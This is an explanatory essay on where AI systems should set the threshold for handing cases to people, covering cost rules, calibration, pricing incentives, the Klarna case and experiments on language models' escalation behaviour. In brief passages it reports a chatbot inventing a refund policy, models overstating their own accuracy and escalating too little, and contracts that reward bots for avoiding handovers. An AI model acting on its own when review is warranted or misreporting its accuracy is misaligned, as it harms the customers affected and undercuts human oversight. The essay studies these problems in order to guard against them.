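# Keeping AI escalation thresholds honest under cost pressure and adversarial users

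## What is an escalation threshold, and where should it sit?

An escalation threshold is the level of confidence below which an automated system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it alone. Insurers can use one to sort claims, social media platforms to sort posts that may break their rules, and companies to sort customer requests. The threshold determines which decisions take effect before a person has looked at them. C. K. Chow, a researcher in pattern recognition, gave the basic rule in 1957 and returned to it in 1970. Later literature uses the terms reject option, selective classification and abstention. A model abstains when it declines to answer or decide, and escalation is abstention where a person takes over the case.

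An escalation threshold is honest if it is based on the full expense of review and the full harm from errors, whoever bears them, if the system applies it as stated, and if somebody checks the cases the system doesn't escalate. It can stop being honest if the organisation uses the wrong figures for expense or harm, relies on inaccurate confidence figures, or has no evidence about the cases that no human saw.

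### One claim

Suppose a policyholder sends her health insurer a bill for physiotherapy. A system compares the bill with the policy and decides to pay, with a confidence of 0.93, which is its estimate of the probability that the decision is correct. The system can either pay the bill or escalate the claim, which means passing it to a human examiner to decide. The escalation threshold is the confidence below which the system escalates. It would pay this bill if the threshold were 0.90 but escalate the claim if it were 0.95. Lowering the threshold lets the system handle more cases alone.

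The number 0.93 is useful only if the system is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches the share of its decisions that are correct. Of a hundred claims with a confidence of 0.93, it should get about 93 right. Checking this requires many claims and a reliable answer for each.

Confidence can come from the deciding model or from a separate one. Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, took it from the probabilities that trained classifiers compute and from numbers that language models wrote beside their answers. Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning*, trained a second model that used the shape of recent data to predict which forecasts would be badly wrong. Within one dataset, its ranking of errors had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.90 with the true ranking. The ranking got worse on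 a different dataset, but largely recovered after the researchers adapted the second model to part of the new data.

Two more quantities describe the system as a whole. Coverage is the share of cases that the system handles without a human, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) gave both their standard form in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. It is easy to divide the errors by all cases by mistake, which understates selective risk. In Gupta's main test, a classifier sent 3.5% of all IT support tickets to the wrong queue, but it had routed only 70.5% of the tickets itself, so its selective risk was 5.0%.

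### The cost rule

Where should the line sit? Let r be the cost of having a person review a case, and w the cost of a wrong decision. Assume for now that a correct automated decision costs nothing and that the reviewer always gets the case right. If the system decides alone and is correct with probability p, the expected cost is (1 − p) × w. If it escalates, the cost is r, for certain. Escalation is the cheaper course whenever

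r < (1 − p) × w, which is the same as p < 1 − r/w.

The threshold should be 1 − r/w, where r is the cost of a review and w is the cost of an error, so it depends only on the ratio of the two. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 0.75. At ten times it is 0.90, and at fifty times it is 0.98. If an error costs no more than a review, the threshold drops to zero and there is no reason to escalate anything.

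DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive this rule for AI agents in *Act or Escalate?* and prove that moving away from it in either direction adds cost. Their proof raises the threshold τ by a tiny step, so that cases exactly at τ, which used to cost (1 − τ) × w each, now cost r each. If f(τ) is the density of cases at that confidence, total cost changes at the rate f(τ) × [r − (1 − τ) × w]. This rate is negative when τ is below 1 − r/w, so raising the threshold saves money, and positive when τ is above 1 − r/w, so raising it further wastes money.

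The same expression is close to zero near the best threshold, so an organisation that knows its costs only roughly can still set a decent one. If cases are spread evenly around the best threshold, the loss grows with the square of the distance from it, so a threshold ten points off causes about a hundred times the loss of one that is one point off. The loss also depends on how many cases are nearby. If no case has a confidence between two values, moving the threshold within that range changes nothing.

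### Two lines instead of one

Yes-or-no decisions are often clearer in terms of the probability that the right answer is yes. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes Chow's rule this way, with a penalty of 1 for an error and c for a referral. The system decides yes when the probability is above 1 − c, decides no when it is below c, and refers everything in between. If c is 0.2, the system decides yes above 0.8 and no below 0.2.

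These two thresholds are symmetric only because both kinds of mistake cost the same, which is often not true in insurance. Suppose a review costs $20, wrongly paying a bill costs $200, and wrongly refusing one costs $1,000 because the patient goes without treatment. The system should then pay without review when the probability that the claim is valid exceeds 1 − 20/200, or 0.90, and refuse without review only when that probability is below 20/1,000, or 0.02. It can approve claims fairly freely but should almost never refuse one without a human, a difference that a single "confidence" figure would not show.

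*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a way to place the two lines without relying on the formula. The method uses a classifier's record of true and false positives to find the pair of lines with the lowest total cost. In theory it gives the same answer as Chow's rule, but the paper cites studies in which it did better on real data. However, it needs past cases with known answers, including the kinds of cases the system will later settle alone.

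### A month of claims

An insurer might receive 10,000 claims a month, where a review costs $20 and a wrong decision costs $200, whether it approves or denies the claim. The review cost is realistic in scale, since Gupta quotes a North American average of $17.19 for one call to an IT help desk. The system's confidence is 0.99 on 6,000 of the claims, 0.93 on 2,000, 0.80 on 1,000 and 0.65 on the last 1,000. If these confidence figures are calibrated and reviewers make no mistakes, the best escalation threshold is 1 − 20/200, or 0.90.

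At 0.90 the system escalates the two least certain groups, 2,000 claims in all, and the reviews cost $40,000. It settles the other 8,000 alone. Among the 6,000 claims at 0.99 it gets 60 wrong, and among the 2,000 at 0.93 it gets 140 wrong. That makes 200 errors, which cost another $40,000. The total is $80,000, coverage is 80%, and selective risk is 200 out of 8,000, or 2.5%. Other lines do worse:

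| Threshold | Claims escalated | Coverage | Errors left | Selective risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No escalation | 0 | 100% | 750 | 7.5% | $150,000 |
| 0.70 | 1,000 | 90% | 400 | 4.4% | $100,000 |
| 0.90 | 2,000 | 80% | 200 | 2.5% | $80,000 |
| 0.95 | 4,000 | 60% | 60 | 1.0% | $92,000 |
| Everything escalated | 10,000 | 0% | 0 | none | $200,000 |

Setting the threshold honestly therefore means knowingly accepting 200 wrong decisions a month. Catching 140 of them would take 2,000 more reviews, which would cost $40,000 and save $28,000. Someone who objects to leaving those 140 errors is disputing the $200 cost assigned to each one. They may have a good case, but they should argue for a higher figure instead of moving the threshold by feel.

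The table also shows why the threshold should depend on the marginal error rate rather than selective risk. The marginal error rate is the error rate among automated cases just above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.90 it is 7%, because the claims just above the threshold are those at 0.93. Review becomes cheaper than automation once that rate exceeds r/w, here 10%. Comparing the 10% with the selective risk of 2.5% overstates the room to automate more. That comparison would even allow the insurer to stop escalating altogether, since selective risk would still be only 7.5%. But the 1,000 lowest-scoring claims would then go wrong 35% of the time, at an expected cost of $70 each, which a $20 review would have prevented.

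### Risk against coverage

El-Yaniv and Wiener call the relation between selective risk and coverage the risk-coverage trade-off. They plot one against the other and ask which combinations a learning system can achieve. The curve runs from full coverage, where the system decides every case whatever the resulting error rate, to zero risk, where it decides only the cases it cannot get wrong. An organisation can choose any point on the curve by moving its threshold, but it needs a better model to reach a point beyond the curve.

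Requiring zero risk can leave a system with no coverage, even under favorable assumptions. El-Yaniv and Wiener study a setting in which some fixed rule always gives the right answer and the learner knows that this rule is among its candidates. The safest strategy is to keep every candidate that fits all the training examples and decide a new case only when all the remaining candidates agree. This strategy never errs, because the true rule is always among them. If the number of candidates is finite, the share of cases it declines shrinks in proportion to one over the number of training examples. With infinitely many candidates, that guarantee disappears. Even for simple linear classifiers, El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a distribution of cases on which any learner that ensures zero error must decline everything. Insurance claims are messier than this setting because two identical files can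 have different right answers, so a promise of error-free automation with useful coverage deserves suspicion.

Between the two ends, each further review prevents fewer errors. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates Chow's result that when errors are plotted against referrals, the slope of the curve equals the rejection threshold, measured as a probability of error. The insurer's first 1,000 reviews, spent on the claims at 0.65, prevent 350 errors at about $57 each. The next 1,000 prevent 200 errors at $100 each. Preventing an error costs about $286 among the claims at 0.93 and $2,000 among those at 0.99. The insurer should stop when preventing an error costs more than the $200 that an error costs, which happens at the same threshold of 0.90.

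Some organisations set the threshold by a risk or coverage target instead of by cost. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* distinguishes two alternatives to the cost-based approach: maximising coverage while selective risk stays under a target, and minimising selective risk while coverage stays above a target. Both are easy to write into a contract, and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to meet a chosen risk level with high probability. But either a 5% ceiling on selective risk or a 90% floor on coverage would lower the insurer's threshold to 0.70, which costs $20,000 a month more than the threshold set by cost.

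Another weakness of a risk target is that the threshold moves with the mix of cases. Suppose the insurer wins new business that brings in 7,000 more easy claims a month, at 0.99. If it now automates everything, it makes 820 errors on 17,000 claims, a selective risk of 4.8%, which the 5% target allows. The hard claims at 0.65 would lose their human review because easy claims were added, even though the hard claims had not changed.

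### When the stated confidence is wrong

The examples so far assume that confidence figures are calibrated, but DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also work out what happens when they are not. If a system overstates its chance of being right by a constant amount μ, a stated threshold of 1 − r/w works like a threshold of 1 − r/w − μ. Suppose the insurer's system overstates its accuracy on the harder claims by 0.12. The claims at 0.80 now carry a confidence of 0.92, so they exceed the stated threshold of 0.90 and no longer go to an examiner. Those at 0.65 carry 0.77 and still go to one. The effective threshold is 0.78, and the monthly cost rises from $80,000 to $100,000. If the system instead understates its accuracy by 0.05, the 2,000 claims at 0.93 appear as 0.88 and go to examiners unnecessarily, which raises the monthly cost from $80,000 to $92,000.

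Gupta's experiment includes a real case of underconfidence, in a word-frequency classifier tested on a public set of 47,837 IT support tickets in eight categories. Gupta set the cost of a correct routing at 0, human sorting at 1 and a wrong routing at 5, which puts the theoretical threshold at 0.80. But of the five thresholds he tried on held-back tickets, 0.60 had the lowest cost. On 9,567 fresh test tickets, the 0.60 threshold cost 0.472 per ticket, compared with 0.556 at 0.80 and 0.763 with no escalation.

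The coverage and accuracy he reports at each line explain the gap. Subtracting one line's results from the next gives the accuracy of the tickets in between. The AI was right on about 85% of tickets with a stated confidence between 0.60 and 0.70, above the 80% at which automation is worthwhile, but on only about 73% of those between 0.50 and 0.60. A stated confidence of 0.60 therefore corresponded to a true accuracy of about 80%. The stated threshold alone doesn't show whether a system is lax or careful, so it should be judged by the error rate just above the line.

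*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* objects that Chow's rule requires exact knowledge of the probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule stops being optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of case. This makes sense where the errors differ by class, because a single threshold won't suit a system that is overconfident on hospital bills and underconfident on dental bills.

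This objection is weaker than it seems because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out, the rule never uses the exact probability. The estimate only has to put each case on the correct side of the line. If the line is at 0.8, the system decides alone at both 0.88 and 0.96, so confusing the two does no harm. This makes the task easier, and an organisation can focus its checks on estimates near the line.

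Even perfect calibration is not enough to make a threshold useful. The insurer's system is right on 92.5% of claims overall. If it gave every claim a confidence of 0.925, it would be perfectly calibrated, but all 10,000 claims would clear the line at 0.90 and none would be escalated. A threshold also needs confidence scores that rank doubtful cases below safe ones. In one setting, Gupta found that the language model GPT-4o-mini gave every ticket the same confidence, so correcting the figure only replaced one constant with another. Rabanser (2025) points out in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that a correction that keeps the order of the scores cannot repair a bad order. Rabanser also warns that both calibration and ranking can get worse when incoming cases stop resembling the training data. An insurer that checked its system in January may therefore have a different effective threshold by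 June, even if it has changed nothing.

### What the rule takes for granted

The derivation assumed that reviewers are always right. If they instead err on a share e of the cases they get, escalating costs r + e × w, and the best threshold falls to 1 − r/w − e. With reviewers who are wrong 5% of the time, the insurer's threshold drops from 0.90 to 0.85. At 15% it drops to 0.75, and the claims at 0.80 are better left to the system. The best threshold therefore depends on the reviewers' accuracy as well as on the model. One response is learning to defer, in which developers train a model to either decide a case or pass it to an expert, instead of adding a threshold to a finished model.

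Reviewers' time also limits how many cases can be escalated. If the insurer's examiners can manage only 1,000 reviews a month, its cheapest option is to send them the claims at 0.65, at a total cost of $100,000. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes Pietraszek's method for minimising cost while keeping the share of referred cases under a cap. The method works within a fixed staff size, but the insurer can also hire more examiners, and each additional review would save $40 in errors for $20 in wages.

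The rule also assumes that people don't tailor their cases to the system. The figure of 0.93 describes a particular mix of claims, sent in by people who gave no thought to the system. A strategic user changes what the system sees to get a preferred outcome. If claimants or clinics learn which wording brings a claim above 0.90, weaker claims will join the group at 0.93, and the group's error rate will rise while its stated confidence stays the same.

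The insurer could easily correct all of this if it could see its errors, but it sees only some of them. Examiners provide answers for the 2,000 escalated claims, but not for the 8,000 automated ones, so the 200 mistakes among those go unnoticed unless somebody complains. Statisticians use the term selective labels when the correct answer is known only for the cases that a human reviewed. With only those answers, the insurer cannot tell whether the automated claims contain 200 errors or 600. A random audit, in which humans review automated cases chosen by chance, can provide an estimate, but it requires some reviews that the cost rule alone would not justify.

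DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that they treat both costs as known and fixed, though in practice either may be uncertain or vary with the context. Rabanser gives the medical example, in which the harm of a missed diagnosis may far outweigh the inconvenience of extra tests, and notes that the costs depend on preferences as well as on knowledge of the field. This uncertainty is tolerable because the cost curve is so flat near its lowest point. The problem is more serious when the person who enters the costs has a reason to leave part of them out.

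If $40 of the $200 cost of an error falls on the insurer and $160 on the claimant, an insurer that counts only its own share will set the threshold at 1 − 20/40, or 0.50. Every claim in the example meets that threshold, so the system settles all 10,000 alone and makes 750 errors. The insurer's own costs fall from $48,000 a month to $30,000, while the claimants' losses rise from $32,000 to $120,000. Leaving out the claimant's $160 lowers the threshold from 0.90 to 0.50, even though the arithmetic is correct and the confidence is perfectly calibrated.

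## What happens to the threshold when escalation counts as failure?

An insurer that ignores its claimants' losses sets its escalation threshold too low. Many organisations lower it further by treating each escalation as a failure and penalising it through a target, a bonus or an invoice, on top of the cost of the reviewer's wages. This can cost the organisation money even while its own reports show a saving.

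### Who pays, and when

The department that runs the system pays for a review immediately, because the examiner's time is on that month's payroll. The cost of an error shows up later, if anyone finds the error at all. A policyholder whose claim is wrongly denied may appeal weeks later to a different team, or she may pay the bill herself and never mention it. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, notes that Air Canada's chatbot made up a refund policy and that the airline had to give a customer $880, although it argued that it was not responsible for the bot's actions. If the customer had not pursued the matter, they would have borne that cost instead of the airline.

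The operator is whoever runs the system and sets the threshold. Let s be the share of the error cost that the operator bears. If half of all errors come to light and the operator pays for those in full, s is 0.5. If it pays only 40% of their cost, s is 0.2. Let f be the extra penalty that the operator counts for each escalation, beyond the review cost r. It might be a lost fee, a deduction from a manager's bonus, or how much a missed target matters in a budget meeting.

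If the system decides alone and is correct with probability p, the operator now expects to pay (1 − p) × s × w, where w is still the full cost of an error. If the system escalates, the operator books r + f. It therefore prefers to escalate only when

r + f < (1 − p) × s × w, which is the same as p < 1 − (r + f)/(s × w).

With no penalty and s equal to 1, this is the ordinary cost rule. The penalty raises the numerator and harm the operator doesn't feel lowers the denominator, so the two effects compound. Once r + f is as large as s × w, the operator's preferred threshold is zero, and the operator does best by automating every case, even those where the system is guessing.

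### The same month of claims

In the insurer's month of 10,000 claims, a review costs $20 and an error costs $200, which puts the honest threshold at 0.90. Suppose that management now books a penalty of $20 for each escalation and that the insurer feels half of the cost of each error. Its preferred threshold becomes

1 − (20 + 20)/(0.5 × 200) = 1 − 40/100 = 0.60.

The least certain claims have a confidence of 0.65, so the system now settles all 10,000 alone. It gets 35% of those least certain claims wrong and the insurer bears $100 per error, so automating one costs $35 on the books, while escalating it costs $40. At full cost, automating one costs $70 and escalating it costs $20. For claims at 0.80, the books show $20 for automating and $40 for escalating, but the full costs are $40 and $20.

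Without any review, the system makes 750 errors instead of 200, and the month looks like this:

| | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims escalated | 2,000 | 0 |
| Errors left | 200 | 750 |
| Reviews at $20 | $40,000 | $0 |
| Errors at $200 | $40,000 | $150,000 |
| **True cost** | **$80,000** | **$150,000** |
| Reviews and penalties at $40 | $80,000 | $0 |
| Errors at $100 | $20,000 | $75,000 |
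| **Booked cost** | **$100,000** | **$75,000** |

Booked cost falls by a quarter while true cost nearly doubles. Claimants bear $55,000 of the extra harm each month, but the insurer also loses money if the penalty is only an entry on a scorecard. At 0.90, it spent $40,000 on reviews and $20,000 on its half of the errors. It now spends $75,000, all of it on errors, so it is $15,000 worse off each month even though its reports show a saving of $25,000.

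Neither distortion alone would have lowered the threshold this much. A $20 penalty with all the harm counted gives a threshold of 0.80, and so does counting half the harm with no penalty. Either way, the 1,000 claims at 0.65 would still go to an examiner, and the true cost would be at most $100,000. With both distortions, those claims also go unreviewed. If the insurer bore only a fifth of the harm, as in the earlier example where $160 of each $200 fell on the claimant, the same penalty would lower the threshold to zero.

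The threshold may also come down in stages, each of which improves the reported figures. Moving it from 0.90 to 0.70 cuts booked cost from $100,000 to $80,000 but raises true cost from $80,000 to $100,000. Moving it to 0.60 cuts booked cost by only another $5,000 and adds $50,000 of true cost. The second step does more damage because it stops the escalation of claims in which the system has less confidence.

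### Containment and deflection

Customer service is the clearest real example, because companies often judge its automation by how few customers reach a person. They may track the containment rate, which is the share of contacts that end without reaching a human, or deflection, a looser term for contacts that a bot or help page keeps away from staff. An escalation lowers either measure, even when it was the right decision.

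Counting escalation as failure is attractive because simple arithmetic appears to show a large saving. Willing (2026), in *Why AI Trained to Say “No” Is Failing Your Customers*, quotes Steve Blood of the software vendor Five9, who describes the usual sales pitch, in which 100,000 contained enquiries a week at €5 each save half a million euros a week, or €26 million a year. This calculation counts every contained contact as a saving and ignores any later costs. If a fifth of those customers later telephoned about the same problem, at €5 a call, the weekly saving would fall to €400,000. Blood complains that the web team reports the containment, the call centre takes the follow-up call, and nobody connects the two. In the formula, s is then below 1 for the web team, even though the company pays for both. Five9 sponsored the article, which contains no measurements of how often this happens, so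 it is better evidence of how the industry calculates savings than of the damage.

Containment also differs from coverage, which counts only the cases the system decides. Containment counts every contact that ends without reaching staff, even if the customer gave up. Suppose a bot receives 1,000 contacts, solves 600, loses 150 customers who give up and passes 250 to staff. Containment is 75%. If the company then makes staff harder to reach, without changing the stated threshold, and another 100 customers give up, containment rises to 85%, although the bot still solves only 600 problems.

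Measuring first-contact resolution can also penalise escalation. Microsoft's *Measuring What Matters* defines it as solving the customer's problem without a callback, transfer or follow-up, and puts the industry average at 70–75%. A bot that recognises a hard case and transfers it promptly lowers the score, just as a bot that fails does. Microsoft also advises that an AI agent that gets stuck should admit it and either ask a supervisor for help or escalate, but a team whose bonus depends on first-contact resolution has a reason to ignore that advice.

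### Paying only for the contacts the AI keeps

Some contracts penalize escalation financially. Intercom, which makes customer service software, charges $0.99 for each resolution by its AI agent, Fin, according to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. It charges nothing when Fin hands over because the customer asks for a person, shows frustration or has a question Fin cannot answer. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* describes a similar model, in which the company charges only when its agent completes a task and escalated cases are free "in most cases".

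For the vendor, r is zero because the buyer pays the human staff, and f is the fee the vendor loses when the AI escalates. The result then depends on what a wrong answer costs the vendor, which depends on how the contract treats a customer who stops replying.

Intercom counts a customer who leaves after an answer without asking for more help as an "assumed resolution" and charges the full price. Sher confirms that this includes customers who leave because the answer frustrated them, unless Fin detects the frustration and escalates. Intercom also charges for a customer who asks for a person and then goes quiet, if the buyer has turned on a setting that collects information before a handover. Under the terms for using Fin with another company's helpdesk, Intercom waits 24 hours before assuming a resolution, and the buyer pays nothing if the customer has asked for a person. SparrowDesk, a smaller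 vendor, charges $0.70 per resolution, whether assumed or confirmed.

Under these terms, Intercom doesn't charge if the customer stops replying after Fin asks a clarifying question, because Fin has not yet answered anything. It also removes the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. But this second rule doesn't cover customers who phone instead or give up.

Suppose Fin has a 50% chance of giving a correct answer, and half of the customers who get a wrong one leave. Intercom then collects its fee on 75% of these contacts, an average of $0.74 per contact, compared with nothing if Fin escalates them all. The refund removes the fee for some wrong answers but doesn't make any of them cost Intercom more than an escalation. Counting only these fees, and not computing costs or the risk of losing the buyer, Intercom earns the most with a threshold of zero.

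Zendesk, another maker of customer service software, has tightened its definition of a resolved request. An earlier rule for some automatic replies treated a request as resolved after 72 hours without a reply from the customer or staff. Under the tiers Zendesk introduced in May 2026, a language model evaluates the conversation after 72 hours of silence to determine whether the AI agent solved the problem. If the conversation fails this check, Zendesk classes it as "contained". Neither contained nor escalated conversations count against the buyer's allowance. The check should catch answers that plainly missed the question, but it relies only on the text, so it could easily pass a confident answer that promised a refund which never came.

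Intercom made a different change and now charges the same $0.99 for certain handovers. It says buyers can now design workflows that meet compliance requirements and "include a human agent when necessary". This removes the penalty for handovers the buyer planned, such as sending every fraud report to a specialist. The penalty remains for handovers triggered by Fin's low confidence in its answer, which are the ones an escalation threshold governs.

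Payment by result largely aligns the incentives of vendor and buyer, but the customer with the problem has no part in the contract. Sierra defends the model by writing "Our incentives are aligned," because the vendor earns only when it completes a task, and the buyer saves money and so has a reason to send it more work. A $0.99 resolution saves the buyer about $16 compared with the $17.19 that Gupta quotes for one call to a help desk. But when a wrong answer harms the customer far more than the buyer, vendor and buyer can agree on a threshold that is too low.

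*Why Containment Is the Wrong Metric in AI Voice Automation*, a guest post by the software vendor CallMiner on Call Centre Helper, argues that contracts push vendors to build bots that resist handing over if success is defined as the absence of a transfer. CallMiner assumes that the vendor earns nothing when a customer abandons the conversation, but Intercom charges if the customer leaves after an answer, so its incentive is stronger than the post suggests. The post's own evidence is one frustrating attempt to cancel a subscription. Pricing terms show that a vendor has a motive to avoid transfers, but not that it has acted on that motive. Buyers of Intercom's Fin also have some control over the threshold because they can write their own escalation rules, and Fin hands over by default when a customer asks for a person.

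### Klarna

The best-known reversal is by Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later. In February 2024 it announced that a chatbot built with OpenAI was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time staff (Fortune, 2024). The company said the average time to resolve a query had fallen from 11 minutes to two, according to Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025). Its total staff fell from 5,000 to 3,800.

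In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in organising this work and that the result was "lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a human. In September he told Reuters, "We probably over indexed a little bit on that," and said that the company had spent six months correcting its course. These statements are somewhat credible because they go against the company's earlier boasts. They also fit the formula, since a loss of quality takes longer to see than savings on staff.

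The correction was smaller than many headlines implied. Ivanova reports that the new scheme began with two freelance agents and that a spokesperson described Klarna as "very much still AI-first". By the third quarter of 2025, the company said its assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million (CX Dive, 2025). *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps* (Mitchell, February 2026) described a push to hire enthusiastic customers as part-time agents. Klarna's *Annual Report 2025* states that customers can ask for a human or a callback if the assistant cannot resolve their issue.

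It is harder to say whether the assistant ever held on to cases it should have escalated. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested it in 2024, called it underwhelming but found that it "passes me on to human support fast", which is the opposite of holding on to cases. Klarna reported no drop in customer satisfaction after the launch and a 25% fall in repeat issues. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that customers complained of generic answers and that the assistant could not handle more complicated questions.

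Both accounts can be true. Leggett describes most of Klarna's queries as simple and repetitive, so good answers to those can keep the average high while the harder ones go badly. Klarna also says that customers are as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, but if the humans receive the harder cases, that comparison favours the assistant. The fall in repeat issues is better evidence, because a customer who comes back with the same problem shows that the first answer failed, but it misses customers who gave up. None of these figures gives the error rate among the chats that the assistant closed without a human, or among the ones it was least sure of.

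The savings are also hard to attribute to the assistant. Fintech Takes reports that Klarna's spending on customer service and operations fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. More than half of that fall came before the assistant's launch. Spending has since risen, from $42 million to $50 million between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, and from $51 million to $58 million between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026 (Klarna, 2026). Revenue grew faster in both periods, so growth alone could explain the increase. The chief executive's own account makes Klarna good evidence that a company can give cost too much weight, but the spending figures don't show whether its escalation threshold fell.

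### When escalating less is right

Escalating too much is also expensive. The insurer would lose more by reviewing every claim than by reviewing none. Customers lose time as well as money. If Klarna's figures are right, its assistant saved a person with a simple question nine minutes on average. Some vendors profit from keeping people involved. Sierra notes that companies that charge for each employee using their software lose revenue when AI reduces the need for staff.

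Part of a penalty on escalation can therefore reflect a real cost. Suppose each escalated claimant waits a week for her money and the wait costs her $10. This raises the full cost of a review from $20 to $30, so the threshold should be 1 − 30/200, or 0.85. An organisation that can identify such an expense behind its penalty should include it in r, but leave out any penalty that only reflects a missed target.

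A better model is another good reason to escalate less, though it doesn't usually call for a lower threshold. Suppose the insurer buys a model that is right on 92% of the claims that used to be at 0.80, and says so. Those claims now exceed the old threshold of 0.90, and coverage rises from 80% to 90% without anybody moving the line. The insurer could have reached the same coverage with its old model by lowering the threshold to 0.70:

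| | Coverage | Errors left | Selective risk | Marginal error rate | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, threshold 0.90 | 80% | 200 | 2.5% | 7% | $80,000 |
| Better model, threshold 0.90 | 90% | 280 | 3.1% | 8% | $76,000 |
| Old model, threshold 0.70 | 90% | 400 | 4.4% | 20% | $100,000 |

A containment report would show the same improvement in both cases. Counting errors isn't enough to judge the change either, because the better model is worth having even though it leaves 80 more errors than before. Those errors cost $16,000, but the model saves $20,000 in reviews.

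A change in the full costs, the reviewers or the meaning of the confidence figure can justify lowering the threshold. If examiners' wages rose until a review cost $50, the threshold should fall to 0.75. If a quick appeal cut the harm of an error to $100, it should fall to 0.80. Less accurate reviewers would also justify a lower threshold, as would a model whose confidence figures understate its accuracy, like Gupta's ticket classifier.

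Drift is a fall in the effective threshold that no such change justifies. It happens because the operator's penalty has grown, because the operator's share of the harm has shrunk, or because the system has become overconfident and nobody has corrected it. An auditor can distinguish drift from a justified fall by the marginal error rate, if r and w include everybody's costs. The insurer's limit is 10%, so the better model passes at 8% and the old model fails at 20%. But measuring that rate requires auditing automated claims, and an operator that counts every review as a failure has little reason to pay for an audit.

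## Do language models escalate when they should?

The insurer in the earlier examples chose a threshold, and its system applied it. An organisation can instead tell a language model to handle each case and ask a person when it is unsure. The model then has a threshold in practice, even though nobody wrote one down, because it usually acts alone above some level of accuracy. In recent experiments, that level varied widely between models, seldom matched the costs of the task, and often barely changed when the instructions stated a different one.

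### The threshold a model already has

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this level in eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. They used records of real human decisions, so every prediction could be checked. The models predicted whether a hotel guest kept a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether crowd-workers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher.

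Each test was a two-turn conversation. In the first turn, the model received a case and a hint from a decision tree, which is a simple statistical model. One hint was that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model explained its reasoning in a sentence and made a prediction. In the second turn, it saw its prediction and chose either to implement it or to escalate. The hint indicates how accurate the prediction is likely to be. Without it, a model that escalates often might be cautious or might just underrate its own accuracy.

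The researchers ran 250 cases per condition and compared the share escalated with the accuracy in the hint. Every model escalated less as accuracy rose. They then fitted a straight line to each model's results and took the accuracy at which the line crosses 50% escalation as the model's implicit threshold. Running the cost rule backwards gives the cost ratio at which each threshold would be right:

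| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error, in reviews, that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means the fitted line stays above 50% escalation all the way to perfect accuracy. Several models' escalation rates went up and down instead of falling steadily, so a single threshold simplifies their behaviour.

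A model's size and family don't predict its threshold. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-5 model was much less cautious than the smaller one. Suppose the insurer from the earlier examples used GPT-5-nano, and the model estimated its accuracy correctly and escalated every claim where that accuracy was below 91%, and no others. It would escalate 2,000 claims a month at a total cost of $80,000, the lowest possible. If the insurer then upgraded to GPT-5-mini with the same instructions, the model would settle all 10,000 claims alone, at a cost of $150,000.

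Models also misjudge their accuracy. To estimate by how much, the researchers removed the hint and looked up which hinted accuracy would have produced the same escalation rate. Models were overconfident in 201 of the 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Their average estimated accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%, but their actual averages were all between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual 78%, but only because large errors cancelled out. It underestimated its accuracy by 38 points in one loan condition and overestimated it by 27 points in one comment condition. These estimates are inferred from the models' behaviour, so they would be inaccurate if the mere presence of a hint made a model more willing to act.

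Overconfidence and caution were largely independent. Mixtral 8x7B gave the highest estimate of its own accuracy, yet it escalated more than almost any other model. Subject matter also affects how often models escalate. Six of the models were also given dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save, and they escalated between 68% and 100% of them, with or without a hint. An organisation therefore has to measure a model's threshold and its calibration separately, using the kind of case the organisation handles.

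### Stating the costs, reasoning and fine-tuning

An obvious fix is to tell the model what errors cost. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju added a sentence stating that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which puts the right threshold at 75%. They also let the models reason at greater length before answering. The table gives the share of cases in which each model made the cheaper choice:

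| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs hardly helped Qwen unless it could also reason about them. Reasoning alone didn't help either, because it improved the model's predictions but also made it escalate less. GPT-5-mini improved with each change and most with both, though it still chose wrongly in about one case in eight. The reasoning runs used only 50 cases per condition, so small differences in the table mean little.

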